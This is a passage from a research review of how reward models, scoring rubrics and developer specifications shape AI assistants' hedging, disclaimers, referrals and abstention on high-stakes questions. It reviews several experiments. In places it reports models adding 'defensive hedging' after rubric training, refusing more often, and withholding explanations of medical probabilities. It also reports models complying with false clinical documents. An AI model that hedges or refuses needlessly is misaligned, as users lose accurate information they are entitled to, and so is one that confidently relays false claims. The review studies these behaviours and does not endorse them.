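The term $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how much hedging the activity contains, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. Removing all of it ($\alpha = 1$) nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy in three models and turned it into a small gain for hedged answers in the other two, DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

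The correction also made the preference depend more on whether the model could identify the right answer. On the exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B now rated the direct version of a right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 34% when it had not. This is much closer to what a trainer would want, because the model now rates hedged answers higher mainly on questions it gets wrong.

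Bias in how reward models judge stated confidence was harder to correct. In a separate test, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label each reward model preferred correlated with correctness. Removing the directions associated with these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Applying the correction at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35. The directions evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as bias, so developers would have to tune the correction for each reward model.

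### When a hedge pays

A penalty on hedging does not by itself make the certainty an assistant expresses depend on the stakes. If a reward model penalizes "probably" equally in every subject, the assistant will learn to hedge less in all of them. Fein and colleagues report their results by test set, not by stakes, so the results don't show whether the penalty is smaller in medicine or law.

Correcting the order of the scores would not rule out a stakes effect either. Suppose a hedge costs $a$ points when the answer is right and gains $b$ points when it is wrong, as in the ideal order. For an assistant with belief $p$, hedging pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

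$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal for a trivia question, the assistant should hedge only when its belief in the answer is below 0.50. If judges consider a confident medical mistake so serious that $b$ is 99 times $a$, it should hedge any medical answer when its belief is below 0.99. An assistant with a belief of 0.95 in each answer would therefore state the trivia answer plainly and hedge the medical one. Both reward schemes rank the four kinds of answer correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between them make the assistant hedge more when the stakes are high, even though its belief is the same. A lopsided penalty distorts stated percentages in a similar way.

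The uncorrected reward models, by contrast, usually take points off for a hedge even when the answer is wrong. In the formula, $b$ is negative, so hedging never raises the expected score, however unsure the assistant is. An assistant shaped only by such scores would sound certain about everything. If assistants do hedge too much on medical questions, as some complain, the caution must come from something else.

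### Rubrics that require caution

Scoring rubrics, or written lists of marking criteria, could lead AI assistants to express less certainty when the stakes are high. Two recent rubrics, one for general information and one for family carers, require different forms of caution.

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for judging answers to real users' questions. Under "Overreliance Prevention", an answer fails if it gives personalised, high-stakes guidance without a disclaimer or a referral to a professional. The examples include advice on gambling or debt and emotional guidance that doesn't point the user to support. An answer that only explains a general concept, such as what a mortgage is, passes without a disclaimer or referral.

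This criterion explicitly ties caution to stakes, but it doesn't require the assistant to express doubt about its claims. "Don't take out that loan. A debt adviser can help you find alternatives" is confidently worded and would satisfy it. Another criterion in the same set discourages the hedges "I think" and "I believe" as anthropomorphic when they suggest that the assistant has deliberated as a person would. A model that followed both criteria might replace "I think this is risky" with "This is risky. Consult an adviser".

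Ceron and colleagues say that an answer should carry no disclaimer where none is warranted. But their description of a failing answer mentions only missing disclaimers and referrals, so a judge has clearer grounds for failing an answer with too little caution than one with too much. People also found it difficult to decide when a disclaimer is warranted. When two of the researchers independently judged a sample of answers, their agreement on this criterion was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.80 after they discussed their disagreements.

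Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RubRIX*, worked with clinicians to develop a stricter rubric for answers to people who look after relatives with dementia. It has 29 yes-or-no questions about faults in an answer, and the score is the share of faults found. Seven questions, grouped under "epistemic arrogance", cover overconfident claims about diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, over-generalisation, failure to acknowledge an AI system's limits, failure to defer to health professionals, and too little hedging.

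| Form of caution | WildSEEK | RubRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Not required; "I think" can count against an answer | Required on uncertain, probabilistic or person-specific matters |
| Disclaimer | Required for personalised high-stakes guidance, unless there is a referral | Required where advice needs professional judgment |
| Referral | Accepted in place of a disclaimer | Required on medical, psychiatric and safety concerns |
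| Needless caution | Discouraged, but missing from the description of failure | No question covers it |

Read literally, RubRIX doesn't require a hedge on a settled fact. But "person-specific" covers almost anything a carer would ask about a parent, and the examples of poor answers include answers without "may", "might" or "often". An answer can lose marks for omitting these words but not for adding them unnecessarily, so hedging is the safer way for a model to score well whenever the judge might penalise a missing hedge.

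Goel and colleagues used the rubric to revise answers, without training any model. An automated judge listed the faults in each answer, and the model that wrote the answer then revised it. One revision cut the fault score by roughly 45% to 97% on posts from a dementia forum. Some of the added caution was plainly justified. GPT-4o-mini had praised a carer for considering a double dose of a father's pain medicine and ignored the father's talk of suicide. The revision warned that doubling the dose without medical guidance could be unsafe and told the carer to take the suicidal talk seriously.

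Other revisions replaced specific advice with caution. In one case, Claude had told a family that moving a resistant father into care was the right decision and listed what to do next, including seeing a lawyer about power of attorney. The revised answer called it "a complex situation that may benefit from professional guidance". The first answer needed correcting because it had dismissed the father's wishes, but the revision also hedged on whether guidance would help, which was hardly in doubt. The same automated judge identified the faults and scored the revisions, so the lower fault scores don't show that all the added caution was useful. Two clinicians who reviewed 50 pairs of answers found modest but consistent improvements in tone and acknowledgement of carers' distress.

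### How a rubric becomes a training signal

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, went further and used medical rubrics to train a model. Their method, ORBIT, starts from real medical conversations. For each one, a language model writes a list of criteria with points attached, using similar cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, as examples. Good behaviour earns positive points and harmful behaviour earns negative ones. The model in training then writes eight replies, and another language model judges which criteria each reply meets. The reward is the sum of the points:

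$$R = \sum_j w_j \times [\text{the reply meets criterion } j]$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and the bracket is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

One of the researchers' test cases shows how this affects caution. A user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. Four of the 15 criteria are:

- minus 10 points for stating that the tea is as effective as other antidepressants
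- plus 8 for explaining that it may support mood but isn't sufficient treatment by itself
- plus 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effects
- plus 6 for recommending a health professional before using saffron to treat depression

The original model made the false claim that the first criterion penalizes and met none of the other three criteria, so it scored −10 on these four. After training, it avoided the false claim and met the other three, for a score of 21.

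The training algorithm converts each reply's total reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. It then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains four replies to the saffron question. Their rewards average 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 11.6.

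| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the tea equals antidepressants | −10 | −1.59 |
| Says only that the tea isn't sufficient treatment | 8 | −0.04 |
| Also discusses the uncertain trial evidence | 15 | 0.56 |
| Also recommends a professional | 21 | 1.07 |

The last two replies make the same claims with the same hedges. The referral alone nearly doubles the advantage, so training will favour replies that include a referral. Awarding points for discussing uncertainty also improves the answer here, because the evidence for saffron is limited.

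However, the formula has no term for the model's belief. If a rubric for the sildenafil question gave 6 points for advice to see a pharmacist, the model would earn them whether its belief was 0.60 or 0.999, and it would learn to refer people on this subject. If the 6 points were for cautious wording, the model would still earn them whatever its belief, and it would learn to understate what it believes. Whether ORBIT trains a model to express less certainty when the stakes are high therefore depends on how each criterion is worded.

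A rubric can also count one behaviour twice. In another test case, a woman reports severe mood swings a month after giving birth. Advising her to contact emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others earns 10 points, and failing to do so loses 10. That makes a difference of 20 points, compared with 6 for suggesting that she track her symptoms. This weighting is easy to defend given the danger, but it strongly rewards the model for adding the warning to similar conversations.

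Training on about 2,000 conversations raised the model's overall score on the harder part of HealthBench from 7.0 to 27.5. Its score on cases that call for emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 39.9, and its score on cases that test hedging rose from 12.2 to 32.2. These scores measure how well the model handled such cases, not how often it made referrals or hedged.

The communication score fell from 57.5 to 45.3. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to safety criteria such as avoiding false reassurance, which they say led the model to write longer answers and add "defensive hedging". They consider this an acceptable trade-off for catching dangerous symptoms, but they also describe the imbalance as a limitation and suggest adding criteria that penalise verbosity. Such criteria would shorten the answers, but the model could still write "might" about a settled fact unless another criterion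 penalised doubt where the evidence is strong.

ORBIT is the most direct evidence here that rewarding medical caution can increase hedging as a side effect. It does not show how commercial developers train their assistants, and its single hedging score does not show whether the extra hedges were added to doubtful or settled claims.

The reward models penalize hedges, and the rubrics require caution. A confident answer with a referral satisfies both, so they conflict only where a rubric rewards hedging words. The result then depends on how much weight the developers give each score.

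### OpenAI's written rules

Developers also write down how they want their assistants to behave. For example, OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) sets out the intended behaviour of the models behind ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec's principles, so they may influence the rewards as well as describe the intended behaviour.

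The overview of the October 2025 version describes a risk called execution errors, in which the assistant understands a task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. OpenAI lists several ways to reduce the impact of these errors, including avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

This reasoning allows two policies. The first is that an assistant that is unsure of a dose should say so, especially when the dose matters, which can limit the harm and is compatible with reporting its belief accurately. The second, which a trainer could also take from the passage, is that an assistant should sound less certain about doses in general because mistakes with them are dangerous. Only the second policy makes an assistant express less certainty when the stakes are higher but the evidence is equally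 strong. The overview's emphasis on informed decisions fits the first policy better, since a user can't weigh a risk properly if the assistant understates what it knows.

The rules also differ in how easily someone can override them. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, on the site thezvi, reports that an earlier version of the spec made "Express uncertainty" a guideline and "Provide information without giving regulated advice" a developer-level rule. Regulated advice is roughly the kind that many countries reserve for licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers.

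Under the October 2025 definitions, the context of a conversation can override a guideline without an explicit request. In OpenAI's example, a user who wants the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction from the company building a product on the model, or from a higher authority such as OpenAI, can override a developer-level default. If both rules kept their earlier levels, a user who wrote "just give me a straight answer" could reduce the hedging but could not switch off the rule on regulated advice.

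That rule concerns what kind of help the assistant gives, not how sure it sounds. An assistant can state with full confidence that nitrates and sildenafil are a dangerous combination while declining to tell a particular patient which medicine to stop. The rule calls for this kind of partial abstention, which a user may take for hedging even though the assistant hasn't weakened any claim.

Critics often suspect that assistants are cautious to protect the companies that make them. OpenAI states such a concern in general terms. The Model Spec's overview lists three goals: to deploy models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI acknowledges that the three can conflict.

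To see how that conflict could matter, suppose the penalty ratio is 9 for a user and 99 for the company, which could be sued over a wrong answer and earns little from a right one. The user should want an answer when the assistant's belief is at least 0.90, but the company should want one only when it is at least 0.99. At a belief of 0.95, abstaining benefits the company but makes the user worse off. A referral might satisfy both, because it gives the user an answer and may reduce the company's exposure.

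But the overview doesn't connect the legal goal to medical, legal or financial answers. It makes a liability motive plausible but doesn't show that this motive shaped any particular rule. The overview also commits OpenAI to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its consumer products, which would count against withholding a well-established drug warning.

### From rewards to behaviour

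Rewards and rules show what developers or researchers encourage, but a trained assistant may behave differently. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which OpenAI published with an earlier version, described early tests of how well models followed the spec's principles. The tests found both progress and room for improvement.

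Current assistants also fall short of what outside researchers would reward. When Ceron and colleagues applied their overreliance criterion to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the models failed an average of 14% of the time. They failed 7% of the time on factual questions and 21% on questions that called for analysis or advice. A failure usually means that guidance lacked a disclaimer or referral it needed. This is evidence against the idea that assistants attach warnings to everything sensitive, though the criterion doesn't measure how often they hedge.

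The reward-model results have a similar gap, because Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with the five models. They note that other parts of training, such as the starting model and the choice of algorithm, may matter a great deal. A large penalty for hedging may have little effect if the assistant seldom produces hedges for the algorithm to discourage, or if the developers also use other rewards.

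Comparing a model before and after training gives more direct evidence of what the training causes. Zhou and colleagues did this for two families of models and found that hedges outnumbered emphatic phrases before preference training, and the reverse afterwards. But they pooled questions from many subjects. ORBIT compared one model before and after rubric training, but the model had already been trained to follow instructions, and all the test questions were medical. Neither study compares the change on high-stakes questions with the change on low-stakes ones, so neither can show that preference training creates or strengthens a tendency to express less certainty when the stakes are high, regardless of the evidence.

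The missing comparison requires measuring a model's confidence on both low-stakes and high-stakes questions, before and after preference training. Suppose a model states 97% confidence on trivia and 92% on equally well-supported medical questions before training, and 99% and 80% afterwards. The gap has grown from 5 to 19 percentage points, so training added 14. A researcher who tested only the finished model would attribute all 19 points to training, and one who tested only medical questions would miss that the model became more confident on trivia.

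## Experiments that change the stakes and keep the facts the same

Researchers can test whether stakes affect an assistant's certainty by asking it the same question several times and changing only the consequences of a mistake. In the most tightly controlled experiments, models state about the same confidence whatever the penalty. Some models refuse more requests when the stakes are high, but the wording and purpose of a request often affect their caution more than the stakes do. All of these experiments use fully trained models, so they cannot show whether preference training caused any of this caution.

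### Losing points for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval, in which the prompt states how many points a model will lose for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and replying "ABSTAIN" earns 0. The researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer in steps to 100 points. The model must also state its confidence. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so the model has the same evidence for its answer at every penalty.

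The researchers tested ten models on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Under the threshold rule, a higher penalty should make a model abstain more often but leave its stated confidence unchanged.

The models kept their stated confidence steady. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within two percentage points of its average over all penalties. The overall average includes the high penalties, so the gap between low and high penalties was somewhat larger, but still small. Accuracy barely changed either. But the models also answered about as often at high penalties as at low ones, even though most of them should have abstained on most of the hard questions when penalties were high.

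GPT-5-mini shows how much this costs. To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide the points by $1 + L$, where $L$ is the penalty ratio. If a model answers every question and gets a share $a$ of them right, its score is

$$\frac{a - (1-a)L}{1+L} = a - \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the confidence threshold. At a penalty of 99, the threshold is 0.99, so a model that is right 20% of the time scores 0.20 − 0.99 = −0.79.

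On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini scored −0.537, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues calculated that it would have scored −0.087 if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. At a penalty of 99, those scores would mean losing about 54 and 9 points per question. The model's stated confidence would therefore have prevented most of its losses if the model had used it to decide when to answer.

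Even the threshold rule lost points, because GPT-5-mini was badly overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 67%, and its calibration error was 0.58. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is higher than either policy scored.

| Question set | GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
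| GPQA Diamond | 86% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K | 98% | 0.003 | 0.022 |

All the figures in the table are for penalties of 10 or more. The losses are smaller on easier questions because the model makes fewer mistakes.

Wang and colleagues say that the models almost never abstained, but GPT-5-mini's score suggests that it left some questions unanswered. A model that answered every question at these penalties would need an accuracy of at least 37% to score −0.537, and GPT-5-mini's large calibration error suggests that it was right much less often. A model that abstains fairly often still ignores the stakes if it abstains equally often at every penalty.

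The threshold rule works only as well as the stated confidence it relies on. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81% at high penalties, although roughly 97% of its answers were right. Under the rule, it would have withheld nearly all of its correct answers, and its score would have fallen slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002. The model was underconfident, but the stakes did not cause this, because its average confidence across all penalties was also 81%.

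The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, since it asked for their "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, which instructed the models to abstain if they were not confident enough. Abstention rates hardly changed. But neither prompt stated the confidence threshold, so the models had to infer that a penalty of 99 requires 99% confidence to answer.

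### Models that abstain when they are unsure

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to contradict RiskEval. Its researchers found that models do use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. They turned 1,000 factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

The models first had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers estimated each model's belief from the probability it assigned to its choice, after correcting these probabilities using a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. In the new prompt, they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

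GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. An increase of 10 percentage points in its original confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Under the threshold rule, a 77% threshold corresponds to treating a wrong answer as about 3.3 times as bad as a right one is good, though the prompt mentioned no penalty.

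The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged its internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average for questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 500 new questions reduced the abstention rate, to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it increased the rate, to 66.5% at the strongest setting.

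This is good evidence that something in the model's activity controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the direction may partly represent a preference for abstaining. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, so some of the 67% follows almost by definition.

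In the last experiment, the models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, and GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, for example, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because RiskEval compares the same questions at different penalties, while the "safe than sorry" experiment compares different questions under one fixed instruction. A model could abstain mostly on the questions it is least sure about, as GPT-4o did, and still abstain just as often at a penalty of 1 as at 100.

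The experiment with stated thresholds is closer to RiskEval, because the researchers did raise the threshold for answering. But they told the models the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty from which they had to derive it. Abstaining was also more attractive in the threshold experiment. It meant asking for help, without penalty, from an AI that knew all the answers, which is more like making a referral than staying silent. In RiskEval, abstaining earned nothing.

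The choice of prompts and models may also have favoured abstention. With the original threshold prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time in the "safe than sorry" experiment.

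These differences could explain the whole disagreement, but the two teams also used different models and questions of different difficulty. A direct test would give the same models the same questions, with a penalty of 99 in one version and a stated threshold of 99% in the other. For now, it seems most plausible that some models can follow a confidence threshold when a prompt states one but do not reliably work one out from the penalty for a mistake. This matters because someone asking whether he can combine two medicines is unlikely to state a threshold.

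The threshold experiment also shows how a researcher could find a stakes effect on belief where none exists. The probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the four answers reflected the instruction to abstain. When the model gives more probability to the abstain option, less remains for the answers, even if it is no less sure which answer is right. The researchers avoided this by using the confidence they had measured before they offered the abstain option. Anyone who estimates belief from word probabilities in a high-stakes prompt needs a separate measurement like this one.

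### Study notes and hospital protocols

Luo and colleagues set the stakes with tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone, rather than with points. The tasks used documents that contradicted facts all five of their models had learned. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In one example, a young man has a stab wound to the chest, and the signs suggest that blood is pressing on his heart. The right next step is to drain the fluid around the heart, but the document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The document is the same in both versions of the example. In the low-stakes version, the user wants help expanding personal study notes with it, while in the high-stakes version, the user wants to update an emergency department's protocol.

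Luo and colleagues define a task as high-stakes if a specific group of readers will rely on the text as already checked, and if it reaches them through a source with professional or institutional authority. A low-stakes task has neither feature, so the text could do harm only if a reader made a separate decision to act on it.

Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high. The other three showed little or no difference. Each of the five models flagged the false claim at similar rates in the high-stakes and low-stakes versions, so a user updating a hospital protocol was about as likely to get a warning as a student writing notes. When GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B refused, they offered an alternative more often if the stakes were high.

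Refusals in this experiment rarely show doubt about the facts. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found only nine in which the model provided nothing. In about 60%, the model objected to the document's clinical accuracy, and in some of these it also drafted a corrected version. A model that declines to put the wrong procedure into a protocol and names the right one is expressing more certainty about the medicine. The lower compliance of Sonnet and GPT-5.4 is therefore an appropriate response to the stakes, since there was good reason to think the document was wrong.

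The plausibility of the false evidence seems to have mattered much more than the stakes. The five models rated how plausible each document was, and Luo and colleagues compared those ratings with the models' behaviour on high-stakes tasks. As plausibility rose, compliance went from roughly 80% to nearly 100%, with Sonnet accounting for almost all of the change. The rate of flagging the conflict fell from nearly 100% to about 25%, so even on high-stakes tasks the models usually didn't flag a subtle error that contradicted their prior knowledge.

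In a second condition, Luo and colleagues gave the models correct documents with the same pairs of tasks. This is a better test of needless caution, because refusing to use a false document is little evidence of it. A model that becomes needlessly cautious when the stakes are high would accept a correct document for study notes but reject it, or question its central claim, when asked to put it into a protocol.

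When the documents were correct, the models complied much more often and flagged far fewer conflicts, but they still occasionally declined or reported a conflict that should not have existed. Luo and colleagues suggest that the AI that wrote the documents may have introduced unintended errors, in which case some of these objections were justified. They use this condition mainly to check their method and do not discuss whether the mistaken objections became more common at high stakes. The result is evidence against widespread refusal of sound information, but it does not rule out a small stakes effect.

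The scoring could also miss milder forms of caution. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each response on criteria such as whether it completed the task, flagged the conflict or corrected the claim, but none of the criteria measured the use of words like "may" or "probably". An answer that completed the protocol but hedged every correct instruction would still have counted as full compliance.

### Probabilities that models put into words

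Hedging is easier to measure when researchers know which probability the model should express. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates and asked them to summarise each list with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same lists appeared in six settings. Floods, cancer and severe drug reactions had high stakes, gambling had medium stakes, and restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights had low stakes.

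Because the numbers were the same in every setting, a model should have described an 85% chance of cancer and an 85% chance of northern lights with the same phrase. GPT-5.4 came close. It consistently used one phrase for each level of probability, and the setting made little difference. The setting affected several other models, but the researchers found no systematic effect of the stakes across all nine models.

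That overall result is weaker than it sounds, because the main score measures only whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities within each setting. Suppose a model called a 65% chance of northern lights "likely" and an 85% chance "very likely", but called the same chances of cancer "about as likely as not" and "likely". The phrases are in the right order in both settings, so the model could score well while understating the risk of cancer. Detecting such a shift requires comparing the phrases used for the same probability across settings. GPT-5.4's stable choice of phrases is therefore better evidence against a stakes effect than the other models' scores.

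The models also had to pick a phrase, so they could not show caution by declining to interpret the numbers. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) measured that form of caution in *Large language models and communication of medical probabilities*. They found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the medical scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*.

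This result resembles the common complaint more closely than anything in RiskEval. However, the caution it measures is abstention, so a model's confidence about what the number means may be unchanged even when it doesn't explain it. It may also be reasonable to respond differently to an anxious person, for example by offering reassurance or asking what the doctor said. But if the model leaves out the explanation, people with the most serious results are less likely than others to learn what their results mean.

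The two studies suggest that severity can affect whether a model interprets a probability without affecting which words it uses when it must. They differ in too many other ways to establish this. A researcher could test it by giving the same models the same numbers twice, once with the option to decline and once without.

### Wording and purpose can matter more than stakes

A model's caution can also change when both the facts and the stakes stay the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* with 240 decisions about health, money, education or careers, and legal rights. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt describes the odds either as a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome or as a 40% chance of not getting one. Seven models had to recommend the investment, advise against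 it or reply "uncertain".

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 98.1% were into or out of "uncertain"; models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of all cases. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical prompts with three of the models, the answers differed only about 7% of the time, so random variation explains little of the effect.

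The two measures of expressed certainty gave different results. The models rated their own confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating was 0.35 points higher on average when the prompt gave the chance of failure. Three people who read a sample of the answers found only a slight difference in certainty (0.08 points, not statistically significant), though they rated the answers to the failure wording 0.32 points more directive. A study that relied on the models' own ratings would therefore have reported a change in certainty that readers hardly noticed.

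Stating the chance of failure raised the models' confidence by 0.79 points when that chance was 80%, and lowered it by 0.14 points when it was 20%. Models seem to respond partly to whichever outcome the prompt names. In a smaller test, giving both probabilities in the same sentence reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the difference between repeated answers.

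Every decision in this experiment had high stakes, so it did not test whether stakes have an effect, but its results show how an effect of wording could be mistaken for one of stakes. Questions about surgery often mention the chance of complications, while questions about hobbies more often mention the chance of success. A model could give different advice on the two for that reason alone.

The purpose of a request can have an even larger effect. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models statistics that did not justify a causal conclusion. For example, one company's staff wrote reports 40% faster after it adopted AI, but the company had improved its working methods at the same time. One prompt asked for an academic, causal analysis of the data, and the other asked for advice on a management decision.

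An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another possible cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 were cautious in all their academic answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91.7%. In the management answers, the rates fell to between 6.7% and 18.3%.

This is the reverse of the common complaint about AI assistants. The models gave far fewer warnings in the management advice than in an academic exercise, even though a company might cut jobs or spend money because of that advice. More caution would have been justified, because the evidence was weak. But the academic prompt specifically asked about causes, which amounts to asking for caution, and the management prompt did not. Okumura was therefore partly comparing answers to different requests.

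The individual scenarios support this explanation. Nearly all the cautious management answers came from the one scenario in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, the user wanted a plan or help persuading colleagues, and only one of 200 answers was cautious. All six concerned business decisions, so the kind of help the user wanted explains the difference better than the stakes do. But the user asked an open question in only one scenario, so that scenario's subject could also have made the difference.

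The models could still identify the problem when prompted. Okumura asked each model to reconsider its management answers from the perspective of causal relationships, and between 73% and 100% of the new answers were cautious, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of them without seeing Claude's scores and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were Claude's own management answers.

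### Adding "high stakes" to a model's activity

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tried to manipulate the stakes through a model's internal activity instead of the prompt. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts, and treated the difference in average internal activity between the two groups as a "high-stakes" direction.

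Adding this direction while the model answered low-stakes questions reportedly made it hesitate more, add disclaimers, and use words such as "carefully" more often. Subtracting it on high-stakes questions reportedly made the answers more confident and directive, and larger changes to the activity had larger effects. If this is right, the model has an internal signal related to stakes that can make it more cautious even when the question is trivial.

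The evidence is thin, however. Cahyono and Subramanian describe the effects without giving rates, so readers can't tell how often the caution appeared. They tested one model and built the direction from only 100 prompts. The high-stakes prompts asked about breakups, careers, children, moving abroad and investments, so the direction may represent these subjects, or the tone of advice about them, more than the stakes.

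The printed examples are also incoherent. When a user asked whether to take a 20-minute walk or stretch, the altered model gave the cautious but irrelevant advice to think about long-term financial goals before buying a laptop. When another prompt was about leaving a stable job to become an artist, even the unaltered model told the user to leave an abusive partner. After the researchers subtracted the direction, the model replied, "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances", which is hardly more directive.

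The manipulation may therefore have disrupted the model's answers in general. A useful control would add an unrelated direction of the same size and check whether it produced as many disclaimers. A stronger experiment would also use questions with known answers and measure the model's belief separately, which could show whether the "high-stakes" direction makes the model less sure or only makes it sound less sure.

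### Which forms of caution changed

| Form of caution | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Almost none in RiskEval |
| Hedging words | No consistent effect in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, though its main score could miss a general shift |
| Disclaimers | More in the steering experiment, which gives no rates |
| Referrals | Not measured separately |
| Abstention or refusal | Almost no change in RiskEval; more refusals by two of Luo and colleagues' five models; fewer explanations of probabilities in Jackson and colleagues' study |

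Changing the stakes most clearly affects whether a model completes a task or explains a number. Stakes can properly affect these decisions, although refusing to explain a serious test result may still be a poor choice. In the best-controlled experiment, stakes had almost no effect on stated confidence.

RiskEval's results don't show how assistants respond when people could be harmed, because its penalties are only points lost in a prompt. If human or automated judges rewarded warnings on medical answers during preference training, the model would have learned to respond to medical subjects rather than to point penalties. Its stated confidence could then stay the same throughout RiskEval even if it hedged on every question about medicines.

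Luo and colleagues' tasks are more realistic, but their design would also miss caution that the subject itself triggers. The study notes and the hospital protocol both concern chest wounds, which makes the evidence equal. But a model that is cautious about anything medical will be equally cautious in both versions, so comparing them will show no difference.

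## Audits of disclaimers and referrals in assistants' answers

If medical subjects make assistants cautious whatever the stakes, their answers to ordinary health questions should be cautious too. In audits, researchers look for this caution by sending many questions to several models and counting the answers that contain a disclaimer or a referral. By 2025 most assistants rarely said that they weren't doctors, but they nearly always advised people with undiagnosed symptoms to see one, and more firmly if the case was urgent, which is a good reason for a referral. None of the audits matched high-stakes and low-stakes questions on the models' confidence in their answers, so none can show that high stakes made a model sound less certain than it was.

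### Disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues put 500 health questions to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025. The questions came from common online searches and medical websites, with 100 on each of five subjects. They sent each question to every model three times and searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave no disclaimers.

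The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 figure depends heavily on another, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average gives its nine models equal weight, the other eight averaged about 1.3%.

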